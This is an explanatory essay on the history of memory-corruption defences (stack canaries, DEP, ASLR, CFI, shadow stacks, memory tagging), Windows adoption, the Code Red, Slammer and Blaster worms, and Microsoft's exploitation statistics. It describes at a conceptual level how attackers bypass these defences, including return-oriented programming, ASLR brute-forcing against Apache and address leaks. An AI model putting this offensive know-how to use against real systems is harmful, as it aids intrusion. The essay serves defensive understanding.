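DEP blocks injected code wherever the attacker puts it, but does nothing against return-to-libc. *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) says defenders still thought DEP worth deploying because they considered return-to-libc a weaker attack. An attacker could call library functions one after another, but apparently could not choose the next call based on earlier results. The attacker also depended on the functions available, so removing dangerous ones such as `system` might help.

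Shacham showed that neither limit was real. The new technique, return-oriented programming, uses fragments of existing code that end in a return and are often only two or three instructions long. A return instruction takes an address from the stack and jumps to it. An attacker who controls the stack can fill it with the addresses of fragments, so that the return at the end of each fragment starts the next. The attacker supplies only the order of the fragments and some data, because the instructions are already in the victim's memory.

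x86 code offers a particularly large supply of fragments because its instructions vary in length and can start at any byte. Shacham compares it to English without spaces or punctuation. A reader who starts in the wrong place can find "dress" inside "address", or "head" across the boundary in "the address". Similarly, if the processor starts one byte into an instruction, it may find a different, valid instruction that no programmer or compiler meant to put there. Removing functions from the library does not remove these accidental ones.

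Shacham searched one version of the Linux C library and found thousands of usable instruction sequences. A few were enough to read and write memory, do arithmetic, branch and make requests to the operating system, which together allow any computation. Shacham conjectured that any sufficiently large body of x86 code would contain enough sequences to do the same.

A compiler could remove the accidental instructions by forcing all instructions to start at fixed positions. Shacham thought this would hinder the attack but might not prevent it, because the endings of ordinary functions could supply enough fragments. This defence would also require recompiling every library the program used. Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues extended the technique beyond x86 in *Return-Oriented Programming*, so it does not depend on variable-length instructions.

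DEP cannot detect an attack built from fragments of existing code, because every instruction comes from a page that is supposed to be executable. If the system lets programs make data executable, the attacker needs only a short chain of fragments to request that permission for a page of ordinary shellcode. According to isopenbsdsecu.re, PaX has blocked such requests since November 2000, a month after its first release, and Windows got a similar option in 2017.

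Chaining fragments of library code is harder than injecting code. Shacham notes that each fragment does very little and affects the processor in haphazard ways, while library functions follow a standard pattern. The attacker also needs the correct address of every fragment. Without ASLR, a copy of the same library is enough to find them.

### Moving everything

PaX illustrates the ordinary memory layout with the Unix program cat. With the defences off, the program's code started at 0x08048000, the C library started at 0x4001e000, and the stack ended at 0xc0000000.

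When a program starts, ASLR adds random offsets to the positions of its parts in memory. PaX used three offsets: one for the program and the heap that follows it, one for the libraries and other files in memory, and one for the stack. After the 1988 worm, Torek had suggested moving the stack by a pseudo-random amount, which would have left the program, heap and libraries at their usual positions.

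The number of possible positions determines how much protection address randomisation gives. Engineers measure this number in bits of entropy. A position with *n* bits of entropy has 2ⁿ equally likely values, so each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities.

On 32-bit x86, PaX could randomise 16 of the 32 bits in a library's address, which gave 65,536 possible positions. The lowest 12 bits were fixed because they give a position within a page, and a library has to start at the beginning of a page. PaX also left the top four bits unchanged, because scattering libraries across all of memory would break up the space that programs need for large blocks of data. The stack doesn't have to start at a page boundary, so PaX could randomise 24 bits of its address.

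### How many guesses does an attacker need?

The number of guesses an attacker needs depends on whether the layout changes between guesses. A server that copies itself for each connection gives every copy the same layout, just as it gives them the same canary. The attacker can therefore try the 2ⁿ possibilities in order without repeating any. Each is equally likely to be correct, so the search takes (2ⁿ + 1)/2 tries on average, or roughly 2ⁿ⁻¹, and at most 2ⁿ.

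A server that starts afresh after each crash gets a new memory layout, so a wrong guess doesn't help the attacker predict the next layout. With n bits of randomness, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. An attack takes 2ⁿ attempts on average, but the number has no upper limit.

With 16 bits of randomness, an attacker needs an average of 32,768 tries if the layout stays fixed and 65,536 if it changes after every try. Changing the layout as often as possible therefore only doubles the attacker's work, which is the same as adding one bit of randomness.

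PaX's developers did not expect 16 bits of randomisation to stop an attacker who could keep guessing indefinitely. A wrong guess usually crashes the program, so they recommended a separate mechanism, not included in PaX, that detects crashes and stops the program from restarting after a small number of them. If it allowed ten tries, an attacker would have about one chance in 6,550 of guessing correctly, whether or not the layout changed between tries.

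### The attack on Apache

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested PaX with both non-executable memory and ASLR switched on, using a 32-bit Linux machine running the Apache web server. Their version of Apache had no known overflow, so they added one with a 64-byte buffer, modelled on a real flaw in an Oracle add-on for Apache.

Earlier return-to-libc attacks usually needed addresses in both the library and the stack. The library's address had 16 random bits and the stack's had 24, so guessing both at once would have meant searching 40 bits, and guessing one after the other would have meant searching 25. The researchers only had to search the library's 16 bits, because they used a pointer to the attacker's data that the server had already left on the stack.

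With each probe, the attacker guessed the address of a library function that makes a program pause. If the guess was wrong, the copy of Apache handling the connection crashed, the connection closed at once, and the parent process started another copy with the same memory layout. If the guess was correct, the connection stayed open for about 16 seconds. The attacker could then calculate the address of every other function in the library, and used the same overflow again to run a command.

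In ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810. The probes in an average search generated about 6.4 megabytes of network traffic. The attack's speed depended on how many copies of Apache could run at once (150 in the test). The two computers also shared a fast local network, so an attack over the internet might well take longer, though it would need the same number of guesses.

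Shacham and colleagues also considered crash detection a weak remedy. An administrator could hardly diagnose the problem in less than four minutes. A mechanism that shut the server down automatically would let anyone take a company offline with a few bad requests. They cited reports that an hour offline cost Amazon about $180,000 in 2000. If the mechanism reacted only to ten crashes within a minute, the attacker could make nine attempts a minute and complete the search in about two and a half days on average. Blocking the sender's address would not help much against an attacker who controlled thousands of computers.

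"On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization" concluded that the only benefit of this kind of ASLR on 32-bit machines was to slow worms down a little. This is fair for a server that restarts without limit, but less fair for a program such as a word processor, which an attacker may get only one chance to exploit before the user notices the crash. The two and a half days might also be long enough for an administrator who reads the logs to respond.

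### More bits

The researchers looked for ways to get more randomness out of a 32-bit machine. Randomising the top four bits of the address as well would give at most 20 random bits, and an attacker's search would take only 16 times as long. Shuffling the functions within a library would hinder attacks that need several of them, but would not make any single function harder to find, and `system` alone could be enough. They thought moving to 64-bit processors was the most promising solution, because these would probably have at least 40 bits available to randomise.

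The last column of the table below scales up the 216-second average and assumes the same rate of guessing.

| Random bits | Average tries, fixed layout | Average tries, new layout each time | Average time, fixed layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32,768 | 65,536 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 524,288 | about 1 million | 58 minutes |
| 28 | about 134 million | about 268 million | 10 days |
| 40 | about 550 billion | about 1.1 trillion | 115 years |

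An attack with hundreds of billions of crashes would be very hard to miss. But not everything on a 64-bit processor gets 40 bits of randomness. HardenedBSD's *ASLR(4)* (2016), the manual page for a security-focused version of FreeBSD, gives a default of only 18 bits for memory that a 64-bit program asks to keep within the range of 32-bit addresses. Programmers have also made mistakes when implementing randomisation. *Exploiting Linux And PaX ASLRS Weaknesses On 32 And 64 Bit Systems* (Marco Gisbert, 2016) lists several in Linux, including one on certain AMD processors that removed 87.5% of the possible positions, a loss of three bits. It also lists a complete bypass of ASLR on 64-bit Linux that took less than a second.

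The number of bits also matters less if the attacker can test part of an address. On a server that copies itself, an attacker who has found the canary one byte at a time may be able to find the return address beyond it the same way, in perhaps a couple of thousand attempts.

### One leaked address

ASLR moves each area of memory as a block, so the functions in a library stay the same distance apart. An attacker can measure these distances in another copy of the library. If the attacker then learns the address of any one function, they can calculate the addresses of all the others.

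Suppose that one function is 0x2f000 bytes from the start of a library and another is 0x4a100 bytes from it. An information leak shows that the first is at 0x4b62f000. The library must start at 0x4b62f000 − 0x2f000 = 0x4b600000, so the second function is at 0x4b64a100. The attacker doesn't have to guess the address and risk crashing the program, whether the library's position had 16 bits of entropy or 40.

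The leaked value is often a return address, because the stack holds many of them and each points into the program or a library. Shacham and colleagues cite earlier work by Durden, who obtained a return address through a format string flaw, which lets an attacker's text control how a program prints its own data. Durden also showed how to turn certain overflows into such leaks. A remote attacker still has to get the leaked value back over the network, which not every flaw allows.

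Before ASLR, a bug that only let an attacker read a few bytes of memory often seemed harmless. PaX's developers wrote in 2003 that these previously neglected bugs might become useful for defeating randomisation. They also acknowledged in their main design document that an attacker who could read a program's memory could reuse its code with complete reliability. ASLR therefore raised the number of flaws an attacker usually needed from one to two, but it gave attackers a reason to look for bugs that reveal memory.

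### Code that stays put

An attacker doesn't need a leak if some of the code never moves. Compilers traditionally built the main program to run at one fixed address and wrote that address into its instructions, so the system could not simply load it somewhere else. Libraries were easier to move because different programs already loaded them at different places. PaX's developers assumed in their analysis that the main program could also be moved, which usually meant rebuilding it with different settings. They also had a workaround for programs that hadn't been rebuilt.

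A single old module left at a fixed address can undo ASLR for the whole program, because the attacker can take all the code they need from it. A module without a list of exception handlers could undo SafeSEH in much the same way. Wojtczuk's 1998 attack on Solar Designer's patch had already benefited from a table that stayed in place while the libraries moved. Before return-oriented programming, a fixed module was dangerous mainly if it contained or could call a useful function such as `system`. With return-oriented programming, any large enough module will do if Shacham's conjecture is right, whatever its functions are for.

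### What DEP does for ASLR

ASLR also needs DEP. If data can run as code, an attacker who doesn't know the exact address can fill a lot of memory with padding and shellcode, a larger version of Aleph One's trick. PaX randomised bits 4 to 27 of the stack's address, counting from zero. With one megabyte (2²⁰ bytes) of padding, the attacker has to guess only the top eight of those bits. If the layout stays fixed between tries, an average search then takes about 128 tries instead of 8 million. Covering all the possible positions would take 256 megabytes, more than most programs would accept.

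With DEP on, the attacker can still fill memory with data, including copies of a chain of addresses. But those addresses have to point to executable code, and the attacker can't fill memory with extra copies of the C library.

PaX's developers warned against judging such defences one at a time. Non-executable memory alone still lets attackers reuse existing code, and a defence against code reuse alone still lets them inject their own, but the two together block both attacks. The developers were writing about a planned defence that would have stopped code reuse outright. ASLR only makes code reuse unlikely to succeed, so their argument holds for ASLR as long as the addresses stay secret.

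Neither DEP nor ASLR stops an attack that runs the program's own code in its normal order but with altered data, such as Newsham's example of an overflow that changes a stored user identity. Such an attack may not need to know any addresses, and in that case PaX's developers expected it to work every time.

The table compares the three defences against an attack on the return address.

| Defence | Condition it removes | Typical bypass | What the bypass costs the attacker |
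|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | nothing detects the change before the function returns | learn the canary, or take control without waiting for the check | a second flaw or hundreds of crashes to learn it; otherwise, a bug that reaches something else useful |
| DEP | the memory at the address runs as code | reuse code already in the program | more work for each version of the program or library, and exact addresses |
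| ASLR | the attacker knows an address to jump to | leak an address, use a module that has not moved, or guess | a second flaw or a suitable module; guessing takes about 33,000 tries on average for 16 bits and 550 billion for 40, if the layout stays fixed |

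## What made vendors turn the defences on for everyone?

By 2001, working versions of all three defences were public, but they protected only people who recompiled their programs or changed their operating system's kernel. Windows, the most widely used system, had none of them. Microsoft added all three between 2002 and 2007, when worms repeatedly broke into Windows machines whose owners had not installed a patch.

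### How long did adoption take?

Most of the Windows dates below come from *Memory Corruption Mitigations and Their Implementation Progress in Third-Party Windows Applications* (Cevik, 2012), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School.

| Defence | First public version | On by default in Windows | Gap | What the default left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | StackGuard, December 1997 | Microsoft's compiler, 2003; Windows system files, XP Service Pack 2, August 2004 | about 6 years; nearly 7 years | programs that nobody had recompiled, and most functions |
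| DEP | stack only: Dik's script for Sun machines, November 1996; all data: PaX, October 2000 | XP Service Pack 2, August 2004 | nearly 8 years; nearly 4 years | other companies' programs, unless they asked for it |
| ASLR | PaX, 2001 | Windows Vista, 2007 | about 6 years | program files not marked as compatible |

The time between a defence's first appearance and its mainstream adoption depends on which systems count as first and as mainstream. Multics stopped its processor from executing data by the early 1970s, about thirty years before Windows did. OpenBSD had made W^X its default by 2003, about three years after PaX's first release, but it had far fewer users than Windows.

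DEP was delayed partly because Microsoft relied on the no-execute bit in new processors instead of using workarounds like those in PaX. Canaries and ASLR needed no new hardware.

### Three worms, three existing patches

Code Red attacked IIS, Microsoft's web server, through an add-on for searching a site's documents. According to Microsoft's *Unchecked Buffer in Index Server ISAPI Extension Could Enable Web Server Compromise* (2001), the add-on did not check the length of some input, and an attacker could use the resulting overflow to take complete control of the machine. Default installations of Windows 2000 Server were vulnerable even if nobody had turned on the search feature. Administrators could disconnect the add-on instead of installing the patch, but Windows might reconnect it when they added or removed another component.

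Microsoft published the bulletin and the patch on 18 June 2001. The first version of the worm appeared on 12 July and spread slowly, because every copy tried the same addresses in the same order. A version without that mistake began to spread on 19 July. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reports more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours. The paper dates the patch to 26 June, not 18 June as the bulletin does, but both dates are before the worm appeared.

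They then measured how quickly people installed the patch. Every day from 24 July, they picked 10,000 of the machines infected on 19 July and checked whether each was still vulnerable. In the last week of July, the number of patched machines grew by only about 1.5% a day, although the news media had widely reported that the worm would start spreading again on 1 August. The patched share rose substantially, from 32% to 64%, only after the worm returned that day. By 14 August, about 60% of the machines in the United States and 13% of those in China were patched.

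Many owners probably didn't know they had anything to patch. The number of infected machines rose at about eight each morning and fell in the evening, when people switched off their computers and went home. Companies don't usually turn off their web servers at night, so Moore and colleagues suspected that many of the infected machines were office desktops running IIS without their users' knowledge. Even Microsoft had missed some of its own machines, and the researchers found that it owned the parts of the network with the most infected computers.

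The Slammer worm exploited an overflow in SQL Server, Microsoft's database program. Microsoft had released the patch with *Buffer Overruns in SQL Server 2000 Resolution Service Could Enable Code Execution* (2002) on 24 July, so administrators had six months to install it before the worm appeared on 25 January 2003. The worm was 376 bytes and fitted into one network message, so an infected machine could send copies without waiting for replies. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, but by then nearly every susceptible machine was infected. Slammer carried no destructive code, but its traffic overloaded networks, and the consequences included cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

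The Blaster worm exploited a flaw in a Windows service that lets a program on one computer request work from a program on another. Microsoft's *Buffer Overrun In RPC Interface Could Allow Code Execution* (2003) announced the patch on 16 July and noted that the service was on by default in all versions of Windows. Ten days later, somebody posted a working exploit on a public mailing list. The worm appeared on 11 August and contained code copied from that exploit.

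| Worm | Patch | Main outbreak | Days between | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 18 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 31 | over 359,000 machines in 14 hours |
| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 | at least 75,000 machines, most of them within 10 minutes |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 | over 100,000 machines in a week, and possibly millions |

The number of computers Blaster infected is uncertain. One set of network monitors recorded infection attempts from about 106,000 addresses on the busiest day, but none from most of the internet's networks. Microsoft reported that its removal tool had helped clean 8 million computers in January 2004 alone. In *Win32/Blaster*, an account from inside Microsoft, Braverman writes that Blaster reached more computers than any earlier malicious software.

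In all three cases, the bug was known, a free repair existed, and the worm still spread around the world. The worms infected only unpatched machines, so victim counts don't show how many others the patches saved. When Code Red returned on 1 August, it reached about 275,000 addresses on the first day, fewer than in July, and Moore and colleagues thought patching was the likely reason. But enough machines remained vulnerable for them to conclude that "techniques other than host patching are required".

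A generic mitigation also has to reach the machine, and an owner who ignores patches may ignore a new version of Windows too. But a defence that comes with the computer is already in place when a bug is announced, so the owner doesn't have to do anything in the 26 days before the worm arrives.

### The Trustworthy Computing memo

Michael Howard described the months before the memo in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022). In 2001 he belonged to a small Microsoft group that helped product teams, one at a time, make their features more secure. This worked well but could not cover the whole company. Then Code Red and another worm, Nimda, made some customers reconsider using IIS. Howard recalls that the worms also led the C++ compiler team to start thinking about how to add "more defenses" to compiled code automatically.

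Later that year, the team behind .NET, Microsoft's new programming platform, paused development to train its staff and look for security bugs. In December, Howard spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chief software architect. Another executive, Craig Mundie, was already working on a company-wide plan. Gates sent the resulting memo to all full-time employees on 15 January 2002. He told them that when choosing between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". He wanted Microsoft's products to become as dependable as electricity or the telephone.

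Many observers were sceptical. *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) quoted Dan Kusnetzky of the research firm IDC, who said that Microsoft had for years patched whichever program had a problem instead of reconsidering the design that let attackers in. The Register, a technology news site, printed the full memo and suggested that it might be a public relations exercise.

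The memo's first practical effects were mainly on finding bugs. USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a conference slide that cites the New York Times, describes 7,000 programmers stopping development for February 2002 to take security training. Product teams then held "security pushes", in which they removed bugs and reduced the amount of code outsiders could reach. In 2003 Microsoft began releasing patches on a regular schedule. In 2004 it introduced the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security practices for every stage of writing software. These practices came to cover generic mitigations too. Microsoft's *Appendix F* sets out the rule on executable memory and tells teams to test every program they mark as compatible with DEP.

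By Bray's account, Microsoft's compiler team already knew of weaknesses in its canary by the end of 2001, so work on the canary began before Gates's memo. The memo may have helped turn it from an option in the 2002 compiler into the default in 2003, which is the kind of choice Gates was asking for.

### Why not switch everything on at once?

Microsoft introduced a series of articles on its defences by listing the difficulties of designing them, which were compatibility with older programs and the effects on speed, memory use and code size. Compatibility was the main problem for DEP. Andersen and Abella describe a step Microsoft took in 2004 to avoid breaking hardware drivers. Some drivers could not handle the high memory addresses that DEP's processor mode allowed, so Windows XP ignored any memory above four gigabytes.

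Ordinary programs could also fail. Microsoft's *Is DEP on or off on Windows XP Service Pack 2?* describes a Windows desktop extension that crashed because its author had used an old version of a Microsoft programming library. The author's main program used the same version but ran normally, because DEP was off for that program and on for the part of Windows that ran the extension. Microsoft also published the *Application Compatibility Testing and Mitigation Guide for Windows XP Service Pack 2* to help companies test their software before installing the service pack.

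This caution was reasonable. If the service pack had broken programs people relied on, they would have had a reason not to install it, and anyone who skipped it would also have missed its patches.

Recompilation caused a different difficulty because no single company could do all of it. Microsoft could rebuild Windows, but users also ran programs from other companies, and Cevik found that 34 of 45 popular ones contained files from more than one company. A developer who wanted full protection therefore had to persuade its suppliers to rebuild their files. Speed mattered most for canaries, and Microsoft limited the slowdown by checking only some functions.

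Open-source maintainers had raised other objections. Torvalds thought the non-executable stack was too weak, FreeBSD's developers did not adopt a stack check that worked on only one kind of processor, and de Raadt thought PaX's strict rule was incompatible with the Unix standard. Maintainers could therefore leave a defence out of a system even if it added little overhead.

### From opt-in to default

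Microsoft's way around the compatibility problem was to give DEP four settings:

- **OptIn:** DEP covers Windows' own programs and any others that ask for it.
- **OptOut:** DEP covers everything except programs on a list of exceptions.
- **AlwaysOn:** DEP covers everything, without exceptions.
- **AlwaysOff:** DEP covers nothing.

XP Service Pack 2 set DEP to OptIn. Users did not always realise how little this covered, and Ruff asked about it on Bugtraq in November 2004, in *Hardware support for XP SP2 DEP not enabled by default ?*. Eight years later, Cevik found that Windows 7 still used OptIn, while Windows Server 2008 used OptOut. DEP was on automatically for 64-bit programs. Developers had to build new versions of their programs for 64-bit, so Microsoft probably had few old ones to worry about.

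The other defences also spread through new software first, leaving old software alone. Vista moved only files marked as movable, and from the 2008 version Microsoft's development tools added the mark by default. Microsoft describes the same progression for SEHOP, its check on the chain of exception handlers. SEHOP was off by default in Vista's first service pack but on in Windows Server 2008. Windows 7 let individual programs opt in, and Windows 8 turned it on for every program built for Windows 8 or later.

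Cevik's survey shows how much these defaults mattered. It covered 32-bit programs on Windows 7, including browsers, media players and antivirus software.

| Defence | How a program got it | Share protected |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | compiler default since 2003 | 93% of files checked |
| SafeSEH | default since 2003 | 91% of files checked |
| ASLR | default since 2008 | 76% of files |
| DEP | a mark in the file or a request to Windows | 65% of main program files |
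| SEHOP | a change to Windows' settings for each program | 2 of 45 programs |

The defences that developers got automatically were the most common, but they were also among the oldest, and Cevik found that age helped adoption too. The effect of defaults is easier to see within one defence, the canary. It was optional in Microsoft's 2002 compiler, and one of the nine files that seemed to come from that compiler had it. The 2003 compiler turned it on by default, and 222 of its 234 files had it. The difference is large, although nine files is a very small sample. But about 77% of files used a Windows feature that disguises stored code addresses, even though programmers had to call it themselves, which Cevik found surprising.

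Most programs also had gaps in their protection, despite the high averages. Only four of the 45 had canaries in all the files that should have had them, and only four had ASLR throughout. Programs without full ASLR could still contain code at a fixed address that attackers could use.

### Which demonstrations moved whom?

Several of the researchers who built the first defences said at the time that they were responding to exploits. This is fairly strong evidence that exploits in general prompted their work, although how much the tutorial contributed is disputed. Microsoft had access to the same exploits but released no general defence until four years after StackGuard.

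For Microsoft, the best evidence concerns Code Red and Nimda. Howard was there and names the compiler team, but he was writing twenty years later for a company celebration. Code Red spread in July 2001, and by the end of that year the team had a canary and already knew some of its weaknesses, which left little time to build it in response to the worm. Howard recalls the team thinking about "more defenses", so it may have begun work on the canary before Code Red. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* says that Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You" led Gates to send the memo. "I Love You" spread through email attachments that people opened, so overflows were only part of the reason for the memo.

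Slammer and Blaster came after the memo and the first canary, so they could have influenced only the later steps. XP Service Pack 2 followed Blaster by a year, and Braverman wrote in 2005 that Microsoft had since introduced mechanisms against that class of flaw. This fits the idea that Blaster hastened the service pack, but the arrival of processors with the no-execute bit in the same period could also explain the timing of DEP. ASLR reached Windows more than three years after Blaster, too long a delay to attribute to one worm.

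The worms probably pushed Microsoft to act because they cost its customers money and threatened its sales, which an exploit posted to a mailing list did not do directly. Howard's remark about customers reconsidering IIS and Kusnetzky's comment that users had been complaining loudly for some time both support this. OpenBSD's developers adopted W^X without that pressure, since none of the three worms could infect their system. They also controlled most of the code they shipped and had far fewer customers whose old programs might break.

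## How far did exploitation fall, and what did the mitigations leave open?

Attackers exploited far fewer flaws in Microsoft's products in 2013 than in 2010, and stack overflows went from the most commonly exploited kind to a rarely exploited one. Canaries, DEP and ASLR probably caused much of this decline, but Microsoft made several other changes in the same years. Programmers also kept introducing other kinds of memory bugs that attackers could exploit instead.

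### Microsoft's count of exploited flaws

Microsoft's researchers studied flaws in the company's products that allowed remote code execution, where an attacker runs code on someone else's machine, and looked for evidence that anyone had exploited each one. Volume 16 of Microsoft's *Security Intelligence Report* (2014) gives the results for patches from 2006 to 2013.

Stack corruption, which includes stack buffer overflows, accounted for 54.2% of exploited flaws in 2007 and 5.0% in 2013. Microsoft's *When Vulnerabilities are Exploited* reports that the total also fell, from 70 exploited flaws in 2010 to 20 in 2013, so the 5.0% was a single flaw.

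Matt Miller, a security engineer at Microsoft, told the RSA Conference in April 2015 that the company had not seen one stack corruption exploit in 2014. "In practice, this isn't a vulnerability class that people go after anymore," Miller said, according to Threatpost's *Microsoft Data Shows Drop in Remote Code Execution Bugs Being Exploited* (2015), which the security site Vulners republished.

The share of stack corruption peaked in 2007, four years after Microsoft's compiler began adding canaries by default and three years after XP Service Pack 2. The delay isn't surprising, because many people still ran older software, the compiler left most functions unchecked, and attackers knew how to take control through exception handlers before the check ran. The share then fell steeply as Microsoft closed some of these gaps and customers replaced old systems. A simple comparison of the years before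 and after 2003 would therefore have made canaries look ineffective.

### Did faster patching explain the fall?

Microsoft also recorded when the first exploit for each flaw appeared. An exploit that appears before the patch is called a zero-day, because defenders have had no days to prepare. The table gives the figures for 2010 and 2013. The zero-day count for 2010 is the total minus the other two groups.

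| First known exploit | 2010 | 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 17 | 13 | −4 |
| Within 30 days after the patch | 42 | 6 | −36 |
| More than 30 days after the patch | 11 | 1 | −10 |
| Total | 70 | 20 | −50 |

Nearly all of the fall was in flaws that attackers first exploited after a patch was available. These fell by 87%, while zero-days fell by about a quarter. Faster patching alone could produce this pattern, since attackers gain less from a flaw that most people have already fixed. Microsoft gives faster patching as one reason for the decline, along with DEP and ASLR, and notes that more customers were using its automatic update services.

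Mitigations could produce the same pattern, though. They make exploits more expensive to write, and the extra cost matters most to attackers who expect to earn little from each victim. A buyer who wants access to one particular target may pay it anyway. Microsoft's figures can't separate the two causes, and both probably contributed.

Some attackers also became faster. At the same conference, Miller's colleague David Weston said that exploits for newly patched flaws took about 30 days to reach the common exploit kits at the beginning of 2014, and less than ten days by the end of that year. These kits are ready-made collections of attacks that criminals can buy or rent. Faster patching therefore did not end these attacks, even while the number of exploited flaws was falling.

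The decline continued after 2013. Volume 21 of Microsoft's *Security Intelligence Report* (2016) covers ten years and also counts flaws that let someone with access to a machine gain more rights. The number of exploited flaws in this larger group fell by more than 70% between 2010 and 2015. In 2015, attackers exploited only 5% of the flaws before the patch or within 30 days after it. That percentage had fallen partly because Microsoft was patching more flaws.

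### Better tools, different targets and hidden attacks

Static analysis is another possible cause. Static analysis tools examine a program without running it and can warn a programmer about an overflow before the code ships. Microsoft's *Software Defense* (2013) explains why these tools work better for the stack than for the heap. A buffer on the stack exists only while its function runs, so a tool can often follow everything the program does with it. Pointers to heap memory are harder to track because programs store them in many objects and keep them for much longer.

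A canary leaves the bug in the program, so researchers should keep reporting stack overflows while attackers exploit a smaller share of them. Static analysis helps developers remove bugs, which should also reduce the number of reports. Microsoft wrote in 2013 that stack flaws were being reported and exploited less often. This suggests that bug removal contributed, although researchers may also have stopped looking for flaws that had become difficult to exploit. Miller credited the Security Development Lifecycle as well as the mitigations.

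Attackers also changed targets. In 2010, a clear majority of the exploit-kit attacks that Microsoft's security software detected used memory bugs. By 2013, between 84.6% and 98.5% of these detections each month involved the Java Runtime Environment, which many people had installed as a browser add-on. Microsoft thought DEP and ASLR were a likely reason for the kits' growing use of flaws unrelated to memory safety, which still let them infect computers.

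The count of 20 exploited flaws covers only Microsoft's products, but attackers could target any vendor's. If DEP and ASLR drove attackers from Internet Explorer to Java, the mitigations worked as designed, but the number of victims may have fallen much less than the number of exploited Microsoft flaws.

Attacks may have become harder to detect as well. Microsoft looked at 16 flaws in various companies' software for which exploits had appeared between January 2012 and February 2014. Attackers had first used nine of them against particular targets, and only two later reached criminal exploit kits, months after the patches. An exploit used against a few organisations may go unnoticed for years, unlike a worm that infects hundreds of thousands of machines. Some of the apparent decline could therefore come from attackers choosing their targets more selectively.

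The end of the great worms has several possible causes too. PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*, a report on a talk Miller gave in 2019, lists DEP, ASLR and the Windows firewall, which Microsoft turned on by default in XP, among the reasons widespread attacks had become the exception. A firewall can block a worm's message before it reaches the vulnerable program, so it would have helped against worms like Blaster whether or not Windows had canaries.

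None of these confounders makes it likely that the mitigations had little effect. The clearest evidence that they mattered is that attackers added steps to their exploits solely to bypass DEP and ASLR.

### What a modern exploit had to do

Use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, became more common among exploited flaws as stack corruption declined. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) explains an example from its Edge browser:

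1. The browser takes the address of a buffer that belongs to an object in a web page's script.
2. It then converts another value from the script into a whole number. The conversion can run more of the page's own code.
3. That code changes the first object so that its buffer is no longer valid.
4. The browser returns to the address it saved in the first step and uses whatever is there now.

If the attacker's data have replaced the buffer, the browser uses them as its own data. A stack canary doesn't detect this, because nothing has written past the end of a buffer on the stack. If the browser reads a function's address from that memory, the attacker can choose where it jumps without changing a return address.

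Canaries were only one reason for the shift to these bugs. Attackers had also moved from servers to programs on people's own computers, especially browsers. Browsers create and discard huge numbers of objects, so their programmers have many chances to make this mistake.

An attacker who found such a flaw still had to get past DEP and ASLR. Volume 16 of Microsoft's report found that exploits from 2012 to early 2014 increasingly bypassed ASLR by using a module that had not opted in or by leaking an address. They bypassed DEP with return-oriented programming.

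*Windows 10 Mitigation Improvements* (Weston, 2016) breaks down the techniques used in public exploits for Adobe Flash, a browser add-on, from 2013 to 2015. One technique was to corrupt the stored length of an array. If a script's array has ten elements and the attacker changes the stored length to a billion, Flash's bounds check will accept almost any position. The script can then read and write most of the program's memory with ordinary array operations. It can look up the addresses that ASLR was hiding, find the code fragments it needs, and use them to call VirtualProtect, the Windows function that changes a memory page's permissions. Making the page that holds the attacker's injected code executable lets that code run despite DEP.

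In this kind of attack, the attacker uses one flaw both to leak information and to take control. ASLR usually forces an attacker to find a second flaw, but a browser or Flash runs the attacker's script, which can use the same flaw several times. A server that only reads messages gives the attacker fewer ways to do this.

Exploitation was still much harder than in 1996. Miller (2019), in *Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape*, describes a shift over some twenty years from easily exploited stack overruns to complex and expensive chains of several exploits. As exploits became harder to develop, undisclosed ones became more valuable on the underground market. An attacker could earn more by selling one exclusively before the patch than by using it against everyone afterwards, which fits the growing share of zero-days.

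### Checking where the program jumps

Later defences try to stop attackers who can already corrupt memory and know where everything is. One of them, control-flow integrity (CFI), checks the calls a program makes through a stored address, for example when a menu item can trigger one of several actions. The compiler works out which functions the program could legitimately call at each of these points, or at least which ones it ever calls through a stored address, and adds a check before each call. If an attacker has changed the address to a fragment in the middle of a function, the check fails and the program stops.

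Unlike a canary, this check doesn't depend on a secret. It would have stopped the SuperProbe exploit from the StackGuard tests, which replaced a function pointer with the address of injected code. But compilers often can't tell exactly which functions a program might call, and leaving a legitimate one off the list would crash the program, so they list too many. An attacker may then be able to swap one permitted function for another that helps the attack, much as return-to-libc attacks used existing library functions.

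Return addresses need a stricter rule because a common function may have thousands of legitimate places to return to, but only one is correct at a given moment. A shadow stack, the protected second copy of the return addresses, enforces that rule. A return-oriented attack must first return to an address that no function call put there, so the processor stops the program before the chain starts.

Intel built a shadow stack into its processors as part of Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET). Ben Hawkes, who led Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, expected it to help but warned in 2019 that broad adoption might take many years. He also thought it would depend on browsers moving their just-in-time compilers into a separate process. These compilers have to produce new code while the browser runs, so an attacker who controls one may not need to redirect existing code. For attacks that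 only change data, PortSwigger quotes Hawkes as preferring stronger sandboxing, which restricts what a program can do to the rest of the machine once an attacker controls it.

### Tagging memory

Memory tagging is meant to catch the bad access itself, before it has changed anything important. In Arm's version, the Memory Tagging Extension, each 16-byte block of memory has a tag, a number from 0 to 15. When a program requests memory, the system chooses a tag for it and puts the same number in unused bits of the pointer. The processor compares the two whenever the program reads or writes through that pointer.

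Suppose a 16-byte buffer has tag 5 and the memory after it has tag 9. If a program writes 24 bytes to the buffer, the seventeenth byte falls in memory with the wrong tag and the processor reports an error. Tags can also catch a use-after-free. When the program releases memory, the system gives that memory a new tag, so the old pointer no longer matches.

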